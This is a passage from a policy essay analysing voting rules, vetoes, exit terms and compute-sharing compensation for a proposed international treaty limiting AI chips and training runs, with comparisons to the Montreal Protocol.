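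Blocking a new rule also has a larger effect for chips than it did for ozone, because a fixed training limit loosens as training gets more efficient, while an unchanged CFC limit stayed just as strict. The five can therefore get a weaker rule by refusing to vote for a new one. If the treaty instead set a schedule of falling limits, they would need a vote to stop the tightening. The treaty could also let a group block a rule only when a majority of its members vote against it. The rule would then have passed despite the tie in the chip-rich group.

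In the third vote, 14 chip-poor states refuse to support a rule until they are promised access to computing. The other 16 vote yes, which is a majority of the group, but the overall total is 26, one short of the 27 needed. Denying the rule a chip-poor majority would take 15 no votes, while 14 are enough to defeat it overall. When every state votes, the two-thirds requirement therefore protects chip-poor states and the separate majority adds nothing for them, just as it adds nothing for developing countries in the ozone treaty.

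This protection is also fragile. The 14 have to vote no, because if they all abstained, the rule would pass 26 to 0 and bind them. The supporters also need only one of them to switch, so they could offer that state a data centre and give the other 13 nothing. If 20 chip-poor states held out, the supporters would have to win over seven, and a general promise of access might be simpler than seven separate deals.

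Whether the 14 are right to refuse depends on whom the rule restrains. If it restrains only the largest developers, the 14 are asking for payment to accept protection they would get anyway. If it also limits what they can ever train at home, they are making a real sacrifice, as India and China were when they held out for money in 1990.

### Why a major power would want a veto

Aarne and Petrie prefer to give major states a veto over every chip rule update, and they expect those states to reject majority voting. If an update needs 27 of 40 votes to pass, a state needs 14 votes of its own to be sure of blocking it. Without them, the other states could combine against it. They might slow down a type of chip or AI model that mostly one country uses, because of a political quarrel or to force a leading country to share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on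 enough votes to block an update, even if the treaty doesn't call this a veto.

The objection is stronger for chips than for CFCs. A government that lost an ozone vote would be legally bound, but its factories would keep running until it closed them. If accelerators need signed updates to keep working, a government that lost a chip vote might have the new rule take effect in its own data centres without doing anything to enforce it.

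Aarne and Petrie reply that other states might want a large majority to have power over a single state, because that power would stop one country from using AI to dominate the rest. States might accept this if they were uncertain enough about which of them would be the target.

Suppose a state gains 1 when the majority restrains some other country and loses 4 when it is the target. If the state thinks it has a 10% chance of being the target, majority voting is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4, or 0.5, so the state should accept. At 20% majority voting is worth 0, and at 60% it is worth −2. A middle-sized country could honestly put its chance below 20%, but the United States, with 72% of the world's AI computing capacity, could not. The reply therefore works for nearly every state except the one whose membership matters most, and it gets weaker as one country's lead grows.

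States can accept majority voting more easily when none of them would gain much by leaving. The earlier model of whether a major power would stay in an agreement gives a rough idea of how much risk it could bear. At the limits of that model, breaking away was worth about 1.01 and staying was worth 1, so the state could not accept any risk of losing a vote. But if a state that broke away had only a 60% chance of winning the race, breaking away would be worth 0.9 × 0.6 × 1.5, or 0.81. The state could then accept a 20% chance of losing a vote that destroyed half the agreement's value, because staying would still be worth 0.9.

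The closest real test is probably the International Seabed Authority, which governs mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. States designed it before anyone could mine there commercially, when they knew less about who would benefit, so Aarne and Petrie's reply ought to work here. On important matters its council needs a two-thirds vote, and a majority in any of four chambers can block a decision. The United States never joined. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a self-described rough research note, suggests that the reason was the lack of weighted voting, but American opponents also objected to sharing mining revenue. Still, separate chambers weren't enough to bring in the most powerful state, even though a 1994 agreement guaranteed it a seat on the council.

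Current American policy supports the same conclusion. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States would "totally reject" global governance of AI, as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented this as a defence of national sovereignty. The same government accepts some joint texts, and signed the summit's declaration, as did China, but it objects to other countries making rules for it. When the General Assembly voted on the scientific panel, the American delegation asked for a recorded vote and lost by 115 votes.

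### Where chips differ from CFCs

The United States and the Soviet Union shared a voting group in the ozone treaty without any recorded difficulty. Neither expected refrigerants to give it a military advantage, and when both gave up CFCs, neither became weaker relative to the other.

Many people in Washington and Beijing think AI is different. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that no country will remain a great power without its own cutting-edge AI, for economic and military reasons, and that rules like those China proposes would mostly hold back the United States. Chatham House (2026), a British foreign policy institute, concludes that rivals can't trust each other to respect limits on military capabilities, and that quick progress may have to wait until the harm from doing nothing becomes too great.

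Even an identical limit can shift the balance between rivals. Aarne and Petrie point out that if every country faced the same cap on training, the one with the most chips could still run more copies of its models and use them to develop better algorithms. The country with fewer chips would then have a reason to vote for a cap on total computing as well, which the country with more chips would have reason to call an attack.

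The rivals would also have friends in different groups. Chipmaking allies of the United States belong to Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains. In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose 37 members are mostly developing countries with limited AI technology, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. In the 40-member treaty, the United States could block a rule with four other chip-rich states, and China could block one with 13 chip-poor states. Each might therefore have something like a veto as long as its friends voted with it. But joining the Shanghai-based organisation doesn't commit Brazil or Malaysia to vote with China, and neither superpower is likely to rely on other countries' votes for its security.

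AI chips also differ from CFCs in the effect of substitutes. Substitutes for CFCs helped the Montreal Protocol, and DuPont could support limits on CFCs partly because it expected to sell the replacements. Nothing currently replaces large numbers of accelerators for training the most capable models. The nearest substitute is a more efficient training method, which would weaken a chip treaty. A developer that found a way to train with a tenth of the computing could reach the same capability while staying under the limit.

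The last difference is that a training limit could leave latecomers permanently behind. Under the ozone treaty, developing countries got extra years to reach zero, the same end point as everyone else. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations but let people keep using existing models. A country whose companies had already trained a model with 10²⁶ operations would keep it, while a newcomer could train with only a hundredth as much computing. If training became three times more efficient each year, the newcomer could make up that difference in a little over four years, but the draft would also ban research into more efficient training.

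Giving chip-poor states extra time to comply wouldn't solve this. The Montreal Protocol could give India ten more years because the extra damage its refrigerators did to the ozone layer was tolerable. But a model that is too dangerous to train in California is also too dangerous to train in a country with a later deadline. Chip-poor states would need some other form of compensation.

### Computing power in place of money

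At the Geneva dialogue, Uruguay delivered G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) for the main bloc of developing countries. The bloc listed computing capacity among the gaps that governments need to close, along with energy, data and skilled people, and said that financing should be an integral part of AI governance. It asked for voluntary financing, which is less than the ozone treaty provides. The bloc speaks together with China, so its statement doesn't come only from countries that are short of chips.

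There is no lack of proposals for meeting the demand:

- A civil society statement published by the African digital policy group CIPESA calls for a worldwide public computing facility, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory, that researchers in developing countries could use.
- NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) suggests a global framework for fair access to computing, data and skills.
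- *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) would set up AI development funds through the UN, the World Bank and regional banks, and allow computing power to cross borders under controls.

None of these links access with a vote on chip rules. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closer, with a model based on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries give up nuclear weapons and get help with peaceful nuclear technology. Scher and colleagues also suggest offering access to AI infrastructure to persuade countries to join their agreement. But the nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons, which many of the others have resented ever since, and a chip agreement built the same way could cause similar resentment.

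A serious offer, such as 1% of the world's AI chips, might cost roughly $6.25 billion before electricity, buildings and replacements. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so 1% would be 200,000, and the mid-2025 price was about $500,000 for 16. Contributions to the ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund had reached about $5 billion by November 2023, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024), so the chips would cost more than the Fund had collected in over thirty years. The cost would still be small compared with what the largest technology companies spend on data centres in a single year.

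If the 30 chip-poor states shared those chips equally, each would get about 6,700. That many H100s running at full speed could perform 10²⁴ operations in under two days. Every member could therefore train a new model as large as any other member's new model, if the limit were as low as the one in the superintelligence draft. Sharing chips would address the worry about entrenchment better than money alone, although it wouldn't give newcomers the older, larger models or the people who know how to build them.

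The Multilateral Fund paid factories to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals, so each payment left less for the treaty to control. Compensating countries with computing power would instead spread the controlled chips across more sites for inspectors to watch. A few shared facilities would be easier to inspect than 30 national ones, but they would give each country less control.

Control matters a great deal to the countries concerned. The G77 statement says the next divide will be over the capacity to shape AI, and the chairs of the Geneva dialogue, which delegations from 163 countries attended, also stressed moving beyond access, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Countries that borrow computing power can become dependent on those that provide it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes letting the authorities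 revoke a violator's licence to use its chips. Under such a rule, a country that relied on foreign data centres might worry about losing access if it voted the wrong way.

Aarne and Petrie describe a possible way around this. A leading country could place a model on other countries' secure chips, where they could use it privately and the owner couldn't take it back. The chips would prevent anyone from copying the model or removing its safeguards. This would give countries compensation they could rely on. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that hardware-based enforcement doesn't yet meet the standard a treaty would need, so countries couldn't rely on such a promise in a vote today.

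An agreement also needs rules for who decides on access. Neither donors nor recipients can run the ozone fund without the other, and this half of the ozone model seems to transfer well, because countries can vote on how to share computing time without risking their security. Small delegations would need help to take part, since a country that can't afford to send a delegate can't block anything in a system that ignores absent states. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, recommends funding developing countries' seats in AI governance.

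### Four repairs and what they cost

The simplest fix is to require the consent of named states, so that a rule would need approval from both the United States and China as well as the double majority. The first of the three votes would then fail, and neither country would have to trust its allies. Other institutions already protect powerful states in this way. For example, the International Monetary Fund needs 85% of votes to amend its rules, and the United States alone has enough votes to block an amendment.

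Giving the United States and China a veto each would disadvantage everyone else. Aarne and Petrie note that when every approver has a veto, the one most willing to take risks sets the level of risk for the whole system. If the two countries each accepted 70% of proposals independently, both would accept only 49% of them. Other states would also have to agree, in a permanent text, that two members count for more than the rest.

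Chip-poor states might still prefer this to the superintelligence draft, which lets the United States and China rewrite the agreement alone. With the double majority added, the two could block a change but not impose one. I think this combination is the most defensible version available now for rules that limit the most advanced AI. Under a double majority alone, the two could be outvoted, which is too much to expect them to accept when the treaty would achieve little without them.

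A softer version would turn the veto into a delay. Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide satellite communications system, had a similar rule in its early years. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which in practice meant some European support. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5%, and the Americans no longer needed the Europeans. A chip treaty could let an outvoted superpower hold up a rule for six months, after which a larger majority could pass it. In the meantime, a training limit would drift by a factor of roughly 1.7 to 2.4. The superpower might also reject this arrangement, because it would still lose in the end.

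Narrowing the scope would make the worst outcome easier to foresee. For example, the parties could vote only on training limits between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations and exclude military systems. But if they started at 10²⁴ and lowered the limit to keep pace with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, they would reach the bottom of the range in about two years, or about 15 months with a sixfold gain. Any further reduction would require an amendment, the slow process they were trying to avoid.

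Leaving out military systems would make the treaty easier to join but less useful, because a government could move its most dangerous project into an exempt building. Scher and colleagues would allow lighter checks at sensitive sites, such as intelligence facilities, while still verifying that nobody used them for banned work. They acknowledge that the agreement could suffer if other members saw the different treatment as unfair.

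A ban on singling out a state answers Aarne and Petrie's objection most directly, but it's hard to write. A rule against chips with an unusual memory design could hit one country as precisely as a rule that named it, and would be harder to spot. Banning every rule that affects one member far more than the others would also rule out most useful limits, because one member has 72% of the computing. Somebody would have to judge whether a rule had a real safety purpose. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* points to the World Trade Organization's dispute system as a model of clear procedure, but that system lost its appeals body in 2019 after the United States blocked new appointments. Chips couldn't be programmed to make that judgment either. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could turn "don't disadvantage a particular state" into precise code.

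They do suggest a technical safeguard against the crudest form of targeting, in which a majority switches off one country's chips. Each chip would need a current licence, but a signature from any one of several major states would be enough. A country's chips would be disabled only if all of those states refused to sign. This would protect any country that at least one of them supported, unfortunately including a country that had broken the rules.

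The right to leave is the hardest to repair, because a chip treaty needs exit to be difficult. If an outvoted state could leave quickly with all its chips working, the others would have to prepare for a race every time they won a close vote. At the other extreme, the superintelligence draft requires a departing state to give up its large clusters, so the state would lose what it was leaving to protect. A state's decision to stay under those terms is weak evidence that it has consented.

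Aarne and Petrie consider a compromise in which a state that rejected a new rule could let its chips return to their fallback ruleset. That ruleset might allow most ordinary uses but not the development of more advanced models. They think this would make majority voting easier to accept, though probably not for major states, which wouldn't agree to stay out of frontier research indefinitely. It would suit most chip-poor states better, because they do little of that research.

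Another possibility is to give up automatic enforcement. Chips would report whether their owners were following the rules, but they wouldn't block anything. An outvoted state would then be in the same position as one that lost an ozone vote. It would be legally bound but physically able to refuse, and it would know that the others would see the refusal and respond. Aarne and Petrie think such an agreement would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips, provided that monitoring alone could control the dangers, because a state that cheated would gain less of a head start before its rivals reacted. A binding majority vote would also be less threatening to the loser. But a state determined to break a rule could do so at once, and if a single training run were enough to cause a catastrophe, the others might find out too late.
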